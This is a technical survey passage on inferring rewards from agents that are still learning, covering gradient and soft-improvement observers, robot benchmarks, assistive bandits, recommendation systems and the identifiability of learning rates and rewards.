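The soft improver's row isn't a clean baseline, because the observer had the wrong temperature there too. A policy trained on the inflated rewards it inferred may choose too predictably and lose some of the entropy bonus that counts towards the score. Without a run at the right temperature, we can't tell how much of the shortfall of 1.00 comes from the wrong temperature and how much from estimating policies from samples.

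The random improver is a relatively easy case. In a problem with one state, any mixture of the uniform and optimal policies makes the best action the most likely one, so the inversion formula gives that action the highest reward. The sequence also starts from the uniform policy, so the learner has no initial bias toward any action that the observer could mistake for a preference.

Ramponi and colleagues compared their gradient observer with the soft-improvement observer in another grid world, whose five regions had reward weights of −3, −1, −5, 7 and 0. Each of the four learners used a different algorithm: Q-learning, soft policy improvement, soft value iteration or G(PO)MDP, a policy-gradient algorithm that estimates the gradient from sampled episodes. They also included behavioural cloning, which copies the learner's latest policy without inferring a reward.

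The paper reports that the gradient observer succeeded with all four learners. The soft-improvement observer failed to recover the policy-gradient learner's reward, and it needed more learning steps than the gradient observer for Q-learning and soft value iteration. The results appear only as curves of the return, averaged over 20 runs. The axes go down to −60 for the Q-learning and policy-gradient learners but only to about −2 for the soft improver, which suggests that at least one observer did very badly with the first two learners.

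The failure on the policy-gradient learner fits the earlier analysis, in which a soft-improvement observer mistakes a slow learner's habits for preferences. A large number of states adds another source of error, because a policy-gradient learner changes its policy most in the states it visits often. An observer that assumes a full improvement in every state will infer from the small changes in rarely visited states that the choice of action hardly matters there.

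It is less obvious why the gradient observer worked on learners that don't follow the gradient. In the earlier two-armed example, it inferred the wrong sign from a soft improver that began with a strong habit. A learner that starts out choosing more or less at random wouldn't cause that error. The observer also fitted only five weights to many policy changes, estimating a separate learning rate for each step, so errors from individual steps may have partly cancelled out.

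Ramponi and colleagues describe this result as recovering the reward weights, but the curves show only how well a policy trained on those weights performed. They measured the errors in the weights in a separate test, where the learner followed the gradient and the observer knew its policy parameters. With five short trajectories per policy and up to ten learning steps, the errors in the normalised weights were around 0.1 or smaller. They therefore measured the reward error in this grid world directly only for an observer with the right model.

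### Simulated robots

Jacq and colleagues also tested their method on four simulated robots: an arm that reaches for a target (Reacher) and three robots that learn to move forward (Hopper, HalfCheetah and Ant). The robots learned with proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a widely used algorithm that limits how much each update can change the policy. PPO suits the observer in one respect, because it keeps the policy fixed while collecting each batch of data.

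The observer began with a copy of the learner's last observed policy and used the log-probabilities of such a copy as its first guess at the reward. It then refined the reward using the earlier policies. On a scale where the learner's first observed policy scores 0 and its last scores 1, the observer reached 1.54 ± 0.11 on Reacher, 1.53 ± 0.60 on Ant and 1.40 ± 0.25 on HalfCheetah. On Hopper it scored −0.99 ± 0.78, which means that training on the recovered reward had made the copied policy far worse than the learner's first.

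The method failed on Hopper, a one-legged robot that often falls over early in training. Jacq and colleagues suggest that the observer took the states after a fall to be rewarding, but they left this for later work. For both Hopper and Ant, they showed the observer only every fifth update, so it treated five PPO updates as one soft improvement. That mismatch can't fully explain the failure, since the method worked on Ant. They didn't test a learner that actually made soft improvements on these robots, so we don't know whether assuming the wrong algorithm contributed to the failure.

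Ramponi and colleagues repeated the Reacher and Hopper tests with PPO learners, and they note that these learners also violate their own method's gradient assumption. The gradient observer recovered a useful reward in both tasks, though training with that reward was slower on Reacher. The soft-improvement observer failed again on Hopper but did well on Reacher.

The tests also included a third method, T-REX (Brown and colleagues, 2019), which assumes much less about the learner. It takes a set of trajectories ranked from worst to best and looks for a reward that agrees with the ranking. Normally someone who knows the true returns supplies the ranking. For a learner, one can rank the trajectories by time instead, assuming only that later behaviour is better. T-REX found a good reward on Hopper and failed on Reacher, the reverse of the soft-improvement observer's results.

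Ranking by time avoids any assumption about step sizes or exploration, but it discards the information they would provide. As in the driver example, many rewards remain possible when the observer knows only that each step was an improvement. The ranking can also be wrong, since a learner sometimes gets worse for a while. The experimenters gave all the observers only steps 10 to 20 of the learning process, because they considered the earlier steps too noisy.

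The three methods also differed in the kinds of reward they could represent. The gradient observer on Hopper had only two features to weigh, the distance moved and the squared size of the action. The other two had to learn a neural network from scratch. In the reviews NeurIPS published with the paper, one reviewer called the gradient observer's features "very informative" and thought these features could easily explain the difference on Hopper. Another suggested giving all three methods the same features, so that they would differ mainly in their assumption about learning.

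The final paper doesn't include that comparison, but it adds others that the reviewers wanted. Ramponi and colleagues' preprint reported the T-REX results in an appendix, with a warning that the comparison was unfair because T-REX was not designed for this setting. The final version moves them into the main text and adds behavioural cloning in both the grid world and the robot tasks. After the authors replied, one reviewer was still concerned about the significance of the robot results.

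### A good score with a wrong reward

Another NeurIPS reviewer objected that the robot tests show that a policy trained on the recovered reward earns a high true reward, but not that the recovered reward is right. The reviewer asked to see the weights converge, or the method succeed with several rewards in the same environment. The authors' reply satisfied the reviewer enough to raise the score from 5 to 6, but the published paper still reports only returns for the robot tests.

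Two reviewers noticed that in the Hopper results, the observer with the recovered reward did better than the learner with the true one for part of the training. One asked whether the two rewards were substantially different or the result was just noise. A recovered reward might also be easier to learn from than the true one, for example if it gives more immediate feedback.

In a preliminary test on a traffic simulator, Ramponi and colleagues report reward weights for one learner that broke their assumptions. A car learned to join a road whose traffic had priority, using hand-designed rules with adjustable parameters. Its learning algorithm explored by varying these parameters, and the policy wasn't differentiable, so it had no ordinary policy gradient. The observer watched ten updates and approximated the rules with a linear model.

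| Feature | True weight | Recovered weight |
|---|---|---|
| Time | 0.0017 | 0.0401 |
| Jerk (sudden changes in acceleration) | 0.0003 | 0.0174 |
| Harsh slowing | 0.0000 | 0.0001 |
| Crash | 0.9980 | 0.9424 |

The authors describe the recovered and true weights as quite similar. The recovered weights are in the right order, and the distance between the two vectors is only about 0.07. But the true weight on a crash is nearly 590 times the true weight on time, while the recovered weight on a crash is only about 24 times the recovered weight on time. If the time feature adds 1 at every step, a planner using the true weights would accept a crash risk of at most about 0.2% to save one step. With the recovered weights, it would accept up to about 4%. The distance can be small despite this error because the weight on crashes is so much larger than the others.

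Correlation is another way to compare rewards directly. *Multi-Agent Learning from Learners* (Caliskan, Chini and Maghsudi, 2023) extended the soft-improvement method to several agents that learn at the same time and infer each other's rewards. In its experiments, two agents tried to reach a goal in a 3 × 3 grid. In one version, each agent also tried to stay away from the other. In the second, one tried to stay close while the other tried to keep its distance. Both agents made soft policy improvements, so the assumed learning model was correct.

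The correlation between the true and recovered rewards averaged 0.54 in the first version and 0.44 in the second. Caliskan and colleagues also compared each recovered reward with the other agent's true reward. The correlations were 0.55 and 0.47 for the matching rewards, and 0.40 and 0.32 for the mismatched ones. Some correlation between mismatched rewards was inevitable because the two true rewards were similar, but the difference of 0.15 is small for an observer with the right model. The measure may be partly responsible, since correlation can count harmless reward shaping as an error.

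They didn't test agents that learn in other ways. They expect their method to work with PPO, which also uses stochastic policies and holds them fixed while collecting data. They are more cautious about algorithms that update after every action, because an observer can't easily tell which policy produced which action.

Caliskan and colleagues suggest that an observer test its recovered reward by using it to predict the learner's next policy. They prove that if every predicted log-probability is within δ of the actual one, the recovered reward is within δτ(1 + γ) of the true reward, up to shaping. With τ = 0.3, γ = 0.96 and δ = 0.1, the error is at most about 0.06.

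This guarantee depends on the learner making soft improvements. In the earlier example, a slow gradient learner's policy went from (0.90, 0.10) to (0.88, 0.12) and then to (0.85, 0.15). An observer that assumes soft improvement predicts that the policy will stay at (0.88, 0.12), so its largest error in log-probability is about 0.22. If τ = 1, the theorem would then limit the error in the reward gap between the arms to less than 0.9. But the observer infers that arm 1 is better by 1.99 when arm 2 is better by 1, so the actual error is about 3. The fairly accurate prediction is falsely reassuring because a slow learner's next policy is easy to predict without knowing its rewards.

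### Assuming the wrong network

An observer can know how the learner updates its parameters and still be wrong about what those parameters are. A NeurIPS reviewer raised this problem about the gradient method, which first fits a policy of an assumed form to the learner's behaviour. If the learner's policy has a different form, the fitted parameters may change in ways that don't correspond to its real updates. The reviewer asked for a test of this mismatch if the method didn't require knowing the policy's form.

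*Inverse Reinforcement Learning from Non-Stationary Learning Agents* (Sivakumar, Shen and colleagues, 2024) reports such a test with a similar method. The learner used a basic policy-gradient algorithm (REINFORCE) to cross a 7 × 7 grid, and its policy was a two-layer neural network with 16 hidden units. The observer grouped the learner's episodes into bundles of 15, fitted one policy to each bundle and inferred the reward from how the policy changed between bundles. The observer always used the right update rule and learning rate, and only its assumption about the learner's network varied.

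| Network the observer assumed | Average reward of the resulting policy |
|---|---|
| 2 layers, 16 units (correct) | 57.8 ± 0.9 |
| 2 layers, 8 units | 57.9 ± 1.2 |
| 2 layers, 24 units | 57.9 ± 1.3 |
| 2 layers, 32 units | 46.9 ± 3.9 |
| 3 layers, 16 units | 52.2 ± 3.0 |
| 5 layers, 16 units | 54.9 ± 1.3 |

A policy trained on the true reward scored 57.5 ± 4.2. The observer did just as well when it assumed half or one and a half times the right number of units, but its score fell by 11 when it assumed twice the right number. The score didn't fall steadily as the mistake grew, since assuming five layers gave a better result than assuming three. Sivakumar and colleagues conclude that the method tolerates some differences in structure but that large ones affect the recovered reward.

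The recovered rewards in the first three rows may differ in accuracy even though their scores are nearly identical. With the correct network, the policy trained on the recovered reward took the same best path as the learner. Any other reward that favours this path would score equally well, whatever it assigns to the rest of the grid. When Sivakumar and colleagues trained the reward model ten times, its estimates varied most in the states the learner rarely visited, such as the bottom-left corner. Errors in those states would matter if someone blocked the usual path.

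### Varying the mismatch by degrees

Most of these tests replace one algorithm with another, which makes it hard to say how wrong the observer's assumption was. Another NeurIPS reviewer asked for experiments showing how performance degrades as the learner departs from the gradient rule. The final paper tests the four different learners, but not a series of learners that depart from that rule by increasing amounts.

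In their 2026 bandit simulations, Petriconi and colleagues measured how far each learner's choice probabilities were from those of the algorithm the observer assumed. Thompson sampling stayed fairly close, while Maillard sampling and Boltzmann–Gumbel exploration, two other randomised algorithms, were further away. With two and four arms, the errors in the recovered gaps were smallest for Thompson sampling and largest for Maillard sampling. With eight arms, the error averaged over all rounds became very small for every learner, but only because few rounds met the observer's conditions for making an estimate, so Petriconi and colleagues warn against reading this as an improvement.

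The test of a wrong initial variance varied one assumption in measured steps. The effect was greatest when the error concerned the best arm, because every estimated gap is a comparison with that arm. All these errors are in the learner's believed gaps, not the true ones.

*Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* gives a theoretical bound on the effect of assuming a wrong temperature, though for experts that have finished learning. If the observer assumes τ′ when the expert's temperature is τ, the expert's behaviour falls short of the best by at most an amount proportional to (τ′/τ − 1)², measured with the true reward and the observer's temperature. The bound is therefore four times as large when the assumed temperature is 20% too high as when it is 10% too high. The result covers only cases where the rescaled reward stays close to the true one, so it may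 not apply to the first grid world, where the temperature was wrong by a factor of 2.3.

An error in the update rule can have a much more abrupt effect. Take the earlier two-armed learner that goes only a fraction λ of the way to each soft improvement, starting at (0.90, 0.10) with arm 2 better by τ. An observer that assumes a full step (λ = 1) infers these reward gaps from the first step:

| λ | Inferred advantage of arm 2 | Arm the observer recommends |
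|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 1.00τ | 2 |
| 0.9 | 0.68τ | 2 |
| 0.8 | 0.36τ | 2 |
| 0.7 | 0.04τ | 2 |
| 0.6 | −0.28τ | 1 |
| 0.5 | −0.60τ | 1 |

The error in the reward grows by the same amount in each row, but the recommendation doesn't change until λ falls below about 0.69. An experimenter who tried only λ = 1 and λ = 0.7, and scored the observer by its recommendation, would conclude that the method is robust to slow learning. The experimenter has to test several values of λ to find where the recommendation fails, and measure the error in the reward itself to detect the problem before that point. The learner's starting policy also has to vary, because the problem doesn't show up when that policy is uniform.

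Even a complete set of such tests could not show which λ, if any, describes a person. A NeurIPS reviewer wanted evidence from human learners, or at least from a realistic simulation of them. The learners in all these papers are algorithms whose designers gave them the rewards that the observers were trying to infer.

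## Assisting a person whose way of learning is modelled wrongly

So far the observer has only watched the learner. An assistant also acts on what it infers, so a mistaken model of the learner can change what the learner experiences and learns next. *The Assistive Multi-Armed Bandit* studies this problem in theory and in simulation.

In each round the learner suggests an arm to the assistant, which pulls either that arm or another one. The learner then sees which arm the assistant pulled and receives the reward, which the assistant never sees. In the film example, the viewer requests a genre, the service plays whatever it estimates is best, and only the viewer knows how much they enjoyed it. Both aim to maximise the viewer's total enjoyment over time.

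### How an assistant can lock in the wrong arm

Suppose first that the viewer already knows their own taste but sometimes picks at random. The service can play the genre the viewer has requested most often. The paper proves that the total loss stays below a fixed limit, however long this continues. For the film viewer who chooses by softmax with τ = 1, the limit is about 16 units of enjoyment, or roughly five good thrillers. Someone learning alone can't match this, because the loss of any bandit learner grows at least as fast as log T on some problems.

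The same rule can fail if the viewer is still learning. Suppose comedies always give this viewer 0.5, which they know, while a thriller gives 1 with probability 0.8 and 0 otherwise. The viewer is greedy, so they request whichever genre has the higher average so far. They try a thriller first, and it happens to be a dud. If the service breaks ties in favour of the latest request, the run goes like this:

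| Night | Viewer requests | Thriller requests so far | Comedy requests so far | Service plays | Viewer's average for thrillers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Thriller | 1 | 0 | Thriller | 0 |
| 2 | Comedy | 1 | 1 | Comedy | 0 |
| 3 | Comedy | 1 | 2 | Comedy | 0 |
| 100 | Comedy | 1 | 99 | Comedy | 0 |

The viewer never changes their mind, so they lose 0.3 every night from then on. The first thriller is a dud 20% of the time, so the expected loss never falls below 0.06 a night. The paper proves that this can happen to any greedy learner paired with this assistant, for some choice of rewards.

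This viewer would have got stuck without the service too, but the service can also trap a viewer who would otherwise have escaped. Suppose the viewer picks a genre at random on 10% of nights. Alone, they would soon see more thrillers, discover how good those are, and end up losing only about 0.015 a night. With the service, their occasional requests for thrillers are nearly always too few to outnumber the comedies, so the service treats them as mistakes and plays another comedy, which prevents the viewer from experimenting.

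A different assistant works for both viewers. It sets aside some nights for each genre, less often over time but without ever stopping, and on the other nights it plays the genre requested most. The viewer's averages then approach their true values, the viewer's requests come to favour the best genre, and the average loss goes to zero. The proof requires only that the learner suggests the arm with the best average more often than any other.

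### A poor strategy that is easy to assist

The paper gives a counterexample to the idea that better learners are always easier to assist. Its rewards are all 0 or 1. A win-stay-lose-shift learner suggests the last arm pulled if it gave 1, and otherwise suggests one of the others at random. Without assistance, this learner never settles on one arm. With two arms that give 1 with probabilities of 80% and 30%, the learner spends 22% of rounds on the worse arm in the long run.

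The assistant can still infer every reward from the learner's suggestions. If the learner suggests the arm that the assistant has just pulled, that arm gave a reward of 1, and if they suggest a different arm, the pulled arm gave 0. The assistant can therefore run the best available bandit algorithm on these rewards instead of following the suggestions as advice, and together they do as well as an optimal player who sees the rewards directly. This works only if the assistant knows the learner's strategy, because an assistant that counts the suggestions as votes loses most of this information.

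The paper also proves that, for any learner choosing among N arms, an assistant can keep its probability of misidentifying the best arm to at most f only if the learner's suggestions carry at least (1 − f) log₂ N − 1 bits of information about which arm is best. For four arms and a 10% error rate, that is 0.8 bits. In simulations with 12 strategies, regret with assistance tended to be lower when the first five suggestions carried more information (a correlation of −0.82). Less random strategies tended to be easier to assist.

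### Training on one learner and testing on another

The experiments used four arms, each with a success probability drawn at random between 0 and 1, and lasted 50 rounds. For each kind of learner, the researchers trained a neural network assistant on simulated learners of that kind. They then paired every assistant with every kind of learner.

Five learners each used a different rule: ε-greedy with ε = 0.1, win-stay-lose-shift, Thompson sampling, the upper credible limit (UCL) rule, or the Gittins index. Psychologists have used UCL to model people in bandit tasks, and the Gittins index is optimal for an endless bandit with discounting. A sixth agent, called ε-optimal, already knew the success probabilities and made only random mistakes.

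With the right model, assistance reduced the regret of the first four. Win-stay-lose-shift then had a regret of 3.5, close to the 3.2 of the best unassisted strategy. The table gives the change in total reward compared with no assistance, for each actual learner (rows) and each learner the assistant assumed (columns).

| Actual learner | ε-optimal | ε-greedy | Win-stay-lose-shift | Thompson | UCL | Gittins |
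|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ε-optimal | 1.46 | 0.24 | 1.17 | 1.24 | 1.28 | −3.09 |
| ε-greedy | −3.95 | 2.13 | −0.60 | −2.18 | −2.20 | −0.11 |
| Win-stay-lose-shift | −1.97 | 0.94 | 3.75 | 0.80 | 0.10 | −2.21 |
| Thompson | −0.19 | 0.33 | 0.66 | 0.60 | 0.44 | −1.53 |
| UCL | 1.28 | 1.76 | −1.19 | 2.51 | 2.43 | 0.74 |
| Gittins | −1.50 | −1.09 | −0.28 | −0.77 | −0.85 | −0.71 |

The most harmful mistake was to assume that an ε-greedy learner already knew what they wanted, which turned a gain of 2.13 into a loss of 3.95. This result fits the example of the viewer whose experiments the service overrules. Mistaking a win-stay-lose-shift learner for a Gittins learner did almost as much harm.

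The safest wrong assumption was that the person was an ε-greedy learner. The assistant still gained 0.44 on average and harmed only the Gittins learner, whom no assistant helped. Wrongly assuming an ε-optimal learner lost 1.27 on average, and wrongly assuming a Gittins learner lost 1.24. The paper says that the Gittins assistant hurts performance "across the board", but the table shows a gain of 0.74 with the UCL learner. The paper doesn't explain why the ε-greedy assumption works so well for other learners.

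An assistant with the wrong learning model usually did better than one that assumed the learner already knew the rewards. By the table's figures, this was true in 16 of the 20 possible mismatches, and three of the four exceptions involved the Gittins assistant.

Small differences in the table mean little. An assistant can always achieve a change of exactly zero by copying the learner's suggestions, yet the assistant trained for the Gittins learner lost 0.71 when paired with that learner. The paper attributes this to imperfect training. So although the Thompson learner gains slightly more from an assistant trained on win-stay-lose-shift (0.66) than from one trained on the Thompson learner itself (0.60), this is not evidence that the wrong model is better.

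The researchers also tried a version in which the assistant moves first and either pulls an arm itself or lets the learner choose. Assistants trained on learners came to act in three stages. They tried out the arms so that the learner could form an opinion, then watched what the learner chose, and finally kept pulling the arm that seemed best. Assistants trained on the ε-optimal learner skipped the first stage, because a person who already knows the rewards gains nothing from it.

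The paper names two limitations: the learners were all simple programs, and the task had no states.

### Errors that feed back into learning

An observer that only watches can also be badly wrong about the rewards. In a separate test in the same paper, an observer saw five choices and assumed that the learner already knew the rewards. For three of the five learners (ε-greedy, Thompson and UCL), its estimate of the rewards was worse than its starting guess. But the observer did not interfere with the learning, so someone could later reanalyse the same choices with a better model. If an assistant has kept the learner away from an arm, the learner knows nothing about that arm, and even a better model can't learn about its reward from their choices.

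Recommendation systems have this problem whenever users discover their tastes by consuming what the system offers. Yao, Li and colleagues (2021), in *Learning the Optimal Recommendation from Explorative Users*, simulated a user who rejects an option only when another is clearly better, judging by their experience so far. The system observes whether the user accepts each option but not how much they enjoy it, and the user learns nothing from an option they reject. Their method, BAIR, first builds up the user's experience by recommending each option repeatedly until the user rejects it. It starts to treat rejections as final only after this phase.

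They compared BAIR with Track-and-stop, a standard algorithm for finding the best arm, which treated the user's responses as independent readings of a fixed preference. With 100 options and a permitted error rate of 1%, Track-and-stop picked the wrong option 7% of the time, while BAIR was right in all 1,000 simulated problems and needed fewer recommendations. When Track-and-stop ran after the same preparatory phase, which gave the user experience, its success rate fell to 18%, because it ignored the record of acceptances and many options looked equally good to an experienced but still tolerant user.

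The researchers also violated BAIR's assumption by making the user respond at random 10% of the time. With 100 options and a permitted error rate of 5%, BAIR still succeeded 96.5% of the time, against 93.0% for Track-and-stop. But they had first changed BAIR to discard an option only after about 15 rejections, so they had already adapted it to this deviation.

Yao, Li and colleagues (2022) describe a "vicious circle" in *Learning from a Learning User for Optimal Recommendations*. A small bias in early recommendations biases what the user learns, the user's responses then reflect that bias, and the system's next recommendations reinforce it. This error accumulates over time instead of averaging out as ordinary noise does.

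The method works without knowing the user's learning rule, but it needs a lower limit on the user's prior experience and an upper limit on γ, a number between 0 and ½ that measures how slowly the user's estimates improve and how erratically the user explores. When the user's answers are too unreliable to be useful, the system shows them the kinds of item they know least about. The upper bound on regret over T rounds grows as T^(½+γ), so overestimating γ loosens the bound but keeps it valid. Over 10,000 rounds, assuming γ = 0.2 for a user whose true value is 0 makes the bound about six times larger. Of three earlier algorithms that assumed ordinary noise, two failed in the simulations, and the third did tolerably with well-informed users but much worse when the user had little experience of some kinds of item.

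### Underestimating how much someone can learn

An assistant may also recognise that a person's beliefs are wrong but not that those beliefs can change. *AI-Assisted Decision Making with Human Learning* (Noti, Donahue and colleagues, 2025) considers an algorithm that chooses which medical tests a doctor sees, while the doctor makes the prediction. Three tests have true weights of 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1, but the doctor believes the weights are 0.8, 0.2 and 0.15. The doctor overrates the first test so much that seeing its result leads to a worse prediction than not seeing it.

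Suppose the doctor learns a test's true weight after using it once, but the algorithm treats the doctor's beliefs as fixed. The algorithm then shows only tests 2 and 3, so the doctor never learns to read test 1. The average squared error is 0.0925 for the first patient and 0.09 for every later one. Showing all three tests gives an error of 0.2525 for the first patient and zero afterwards, so the total error is lower from the third patient on.

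A less extreme mistake about the learning rate may do no harm. Suppose the algorithm counts each patient 10% less than the one before, and each use of a test removes a fixed share of the doctor's error about that test's weight. By the paper's formulas, test 1 is worth showing if that share is more than about a tenth. An algorithm that assumes a fifth when the true share is a half still makes the right choice. Noti and colleagues find more generally that moderate errors don't change the choice when one test is much more valuable than another, and that the wrong choice does little harm when their values are close. But an algorithm that assumes a twentieth will withhold test 1, and so will never get evidence of how quickly the doctor could have learned to use it.

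Tian, Tomizuka and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Modeling and Influencing the Dynamics of Human Learning*, simulated a similar mistake with a robot arm. A person steers the arm towards one of three trays without noticing that only one has room, while the robot knows which. The arm's motion is an equal blend of the robot's command and the person's. When the robot planned with a model of how the person learns, it pushed harder at the start, the person changed their mind, and the total value of the task's cost function was lower. A robot that assumed the person's goal was fixed pushed too weakly to change it, and eventually just carried out the person's commands.

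They also tested ten real people, using a robot that exaggerated its own quirks to teach them how to control it. The participants steered better with this teaching than without it (p = 0.001), but the study didn't include a robot with a wrong model of how people learn.

Recent theory can also leave out the person's learning about their own wishes. Ananthakrishnan, Bedaywi and colleagues (2026), in *Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games*, prove that a person and an assistant can learn to work together almost as well as any efficient method allows. But the proof assumes that the person sees their own preference at the start of every round and follows a prescribed algorithm, and that the assistant sees the reward, none of which holds for the viewer stuck on comedies.

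### When the person misreads their own experience

An assistant that gives someone plenty of experience still assumes that they interpret it accurately. *From Observation to Intervention* (Biechy, Li and colleagues, 2026) studies a Thompson-sampling learner with confirmation bias, who tends to register a failure as a success when they expected a success. In one simulation, a learner who expects an arm to succeed 80% of the time counts 96% of its failures as successes. Such a learner can stay with a bad arm forever, and after 1,000 rounds the biased learners had 17 times the regret of unbiased ones. An assistant that mistakes this persistence for a preference will keep supplying the bad arm.

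Watching a person's choices may not reveal that their way of learning is modelled wrongly. If their bias doesn't depend on expectations, they behave like an unbiased learner with different rewards. For example, someone who fails to notice half of their successes, on arms that succeed 80% and 40% of the time, makes the same choices as an unbiased person whose arms succeed 40% and 20% of the time. Biechy and colleagues prove that no method can distinguish the two using only their actions. It is an open question whether observation could reveal a bias that does depend on expectations.

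An assistant can detect the second kind of bias by making an arm fail repeatedly and watching whether the learner abandons it, as an unbiased learner would. In simulations, 16 rounds were enough to separate biased from unbiased learners well when the assistant could force the choice of arm, and 27 were enough when it had to wait for the learner to choose it. But the bias in this test was extreme, because the biased learner initially registered only about one failure in 3,600. The test also fails for the person who overlooks half of their successes, since they register failures correctly.

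Biechy and colleagues say that even 16 failures in a row would be far too disruptive in practice, and that assistants should never fabricate outcomes. The test also relies on its own model of the learner. It can only classify people as biased or unbiased, so someone who keeps choosing a failing option out of habit would count as biased.

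## Methods that estimate the learning rule together with the reward

The proof that behaviour can't identify both the reward and the learning rule assumes that the learner could be using any rule. An observer that considers only a small family of rules, such as gradient ascent with unknown learning rates, can estimate some of the unknowns from the learner's behaviour.

### Unknown rates for a gradient learner

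In the version of their method meant for realistic data, Ramponi and colleagues give the observer only batches of behaviour. After fitting a policy to each batch, the observer looks for the reward weights ω and the rates η_t that minimise

Σ ‖Δ_t − η_t J_t ω‖², with every η_t at least ε,

where Δ_t is the change in the fitted parameters, J_t is again the matrix of derivatives and ε is a small positive number.

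The observer alternates between two easy problems. With the rates held fixed, the weights come from the least-squares formula given earlier. With the weights held fixed, the predicted direction of step t is g_t = J_t ω, and the best rate is

η_t = max(ε, g_tᵀΔ_t / g_tᵀg_t).

The fraction is the multiple of g_t that comes closest to the observed change. If the learner moved against the predicted direction, the fraction is negative and the observer uses ε instead. The observer repeats the two steps until the estimates stop changing.

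The data can't determine the overall scale of the reward weights. Doubling every weight and halving every learning rate leaves each product η_t J_t ω unchanged, so both explanations fit equally well. Normalising the weights to length 1, as Ramponi and colleagues do before comparing them, selects one of these explanations without adding any information. *Efficient Inference for Inverse Reinforcement Learning and Dynamic Discrete Choice Models* (2025) also uses a normalisation to select one reward from the many that fit a softmax agent.

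The ratio of the reward weights can be lost as well as their scale. In the driver example, the braking parameter rose by 0.10 on Monday and the lane-keeping parameter by 0.075 on Tuesday. For any positive weights w₁ and w₂, learning rates of 0.10/w₁ and 0.075/w₂ reproduce both changes exactly. The observer that wrongly held the rate constant inferred weights of 1 and 0.75. If the alternating method starts with equal rates, it infers the same ratio, then recovers its starting rates and stops. It would also return any other starting rates above ε unchanged, so the initial guess determines the answer.

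Now suppose the driver practises both skills each day. With true weights of 1 and 1.5, the parameters change by (0.10, 0.15) on Monday and (0.05, 0.075) on Tuesday. Either day gives the ratio of the weights, 1 to 1.5, because the unknown rate multiplies both numbers. In general, a single step determines the direction of ω if the columns of J_t are linearly independent, which requires at least as many policy parameters as reward features. Steps that each cover only some features can also determine it together if the features they cover overlap. For example, a day of braking and lane keeping followed by a day of lane keeping and cornering would give the proportions of all three weights.

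Alternatively, the observer can assume a form for the learning-rate schedule. Suppose the driver practises only braking again on Wednesday, and the braking parameter rises by 0.025, a quarter of Monday's change. If the rate falls by the same factor each day, it halved by Tuesday, and the lane weight is 1.5, which is correct. If it falls by the same amount each day, Tuesday's rate was 0.0625 and the lane weight is 1.2. Both schedules fit the data perfectly and put the weights in the right order, but only the first gives the right ratio.

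Ramponi and colleagues prove an error bound for the version that estimates policies from behaviour, but only for a single learning step with the learning rate set to 1. In a single step, the rate affects only the scale of the inferred reward, so the bound doesn't cover the harder problem of rates that vary between steps.

### Rate, temperature and reward scale in a value learner

A learner that keeps value estimates has a second unknown, the randomness of its choices. Suppose the observer can see each outcome r, such as a number of coins, but doesn't know how much the learner values a coin. Call that value ρ. After choosing an option, the learner updates its estimate by

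V ← V + η(ρr − V),

and it chooses by softmax with inverse temperature β. Multiplying the update by β and writing U for βV gives

U ← U + η(βρr − U),

with choice probabilities proportional to exp(U). Since β and ρ appear only as a product, the observer can't separate them. A learner that values coins twice as much but has half the β makes the same choices, provided its starting estimates are also twice as large.

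If there are several kinds of outcome, the observer can still recover their relative values. It can divide βρ for apples by βρ for bananas to find how many bananas an apple is worth, because β cancels.

Early in learning, even βρ is hard to separate from η. If a learner starts with U = 0 and an option pays one coin every time, then after n tries

U = βρ[1 − (1 − η)ⁿ],

which is close to nηβρ while nη is small. The table compares two learners for which ηβρ is 0.3, choosing between this option and one whose estimate stays at zero.

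| Payments so far | Chooses the paying option if η = 0.1, βρ = 3 | If η = 0.3, βρ = 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 57% | 57% |
| 2 | 64% | 62% |
| 5 | 77% | 70% |
| 10 | 88% | 73% |
| 20 | 93% | 73% |

After two payments, the observer would need nearly 5,000 choices at that stage to detect the difference at two standard errors. After five payments, it would need about 130. An observer that sees only the beginning of learning can therefore mistake a fast learner with a weak preference for a slow learner with a strong one.

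Rewards and learning rates are even harder to tell apart in models with more than one learning rate. *Reward function compression facilitates goal-dependent reinforcement learning* (2025), a study of human learning, uses models with a separate multiplier on the learning rate after negative outcomes. Someone who hardly reacts to a loss may not mind losing, or may learn slowly from losses. Early choices are compatible with both explanations, so the relative values of gains and losses are uncertain too.

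The same study fixes β at 25 in all its models because β trades off with parameters such as the learning rate, η. It describes this as common practice. If the observer also sets ρ to 1, any error in βρ has to distort the estimate of another parameter, which early in learning is η. For example, if β is really 12.5 and η is 0.2, an observer that assumes β = 25 will estimate η as about 0.1.

*Parameter estimation in softmax decision-making models with linear objective functions* (2015) treats both η and the temperature as unknown for this kind of learner, but it assumes the reward equals the payoff (ρ = 1). It also covers a temperature that falls according to a known formula with an unknown parameter.

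When a learner's choices are very consistent, the observer can put a lower limit on βρ but can hardly estimate it. According to *The Importance of Constraint Smoothness for Parameter Estimation in Computational Cognitive Modeling* (2018), raising β above about 10 has little visible effect on choices. For example, if two options differ in value by 0.5, a learner with β = 10 picks the better one 99.3% of the time, and one with β = 20 almost always does.

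### Inferring beliefs as they change

*Inverse Contextual Bandits* (Hüyük, Jarrett and van der Schaar, 2022) estimates a learner's reward together with its changing beliefs about that reward. The main example is allocating livers for transplant. Each time an organ arrives, clinicians choose a patient, and the observer sees eight features of each possible match, such as the patient's age and blood test results. The reward is a weighted sum of these features plus random noise. The clinicians don't know the true weights ω at first, and the observer never sees the rewards they receive.

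In the first version of the method, the learner's belief about ω is a normal distribution with mean μ and covariance Σ. After choosing a match with features x and receiving reward r, the learner updates this belief by Bayes' rule:

Σ′⁻¹ = Σ⁻¹ + xxᵀ/σ²
μ′ = Σ′(Σ⁻¹μ + rx/σ²),

where σ² is the variance of the reward noise. For each decision, the learner draws one set of weights from its belief and chooses by softmax using those weights.

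In this model, σ² and the initial variance Σ₁ determine the learning rate, which is not a separate parameter. With a single feature equal to 1, the nth update moves μ by a fraction 1/(n + σ²/Σ₁) of the surprise. If σ² is 0.01, a learner with an initial variance of 0.01 has rates of 1/2, 1/3, 1/4 and so on, while one with an initial variance of 0.001 starts at 1/11. By estimating the initial belief, the observer therefore also estimates how quickly the learner updates μ.

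The observer starts with a guess at ω and the initial belief, then alternates between two steps:

1. It simulates many possible histories of the unseen rewards and of the weights that the learner drew, favouring those that would explain the recorded choices.
2. It adjusts ω and the initial belief to make these histories more probable.

The observer has to supply β and σ. Fixing β sets the scale of the reward, so a wrong β would distort it. In the simulations, the researchers created the learners with β = 20 and σ = 0.10 and gave the observer the same values. They didn't test wrong values of either.

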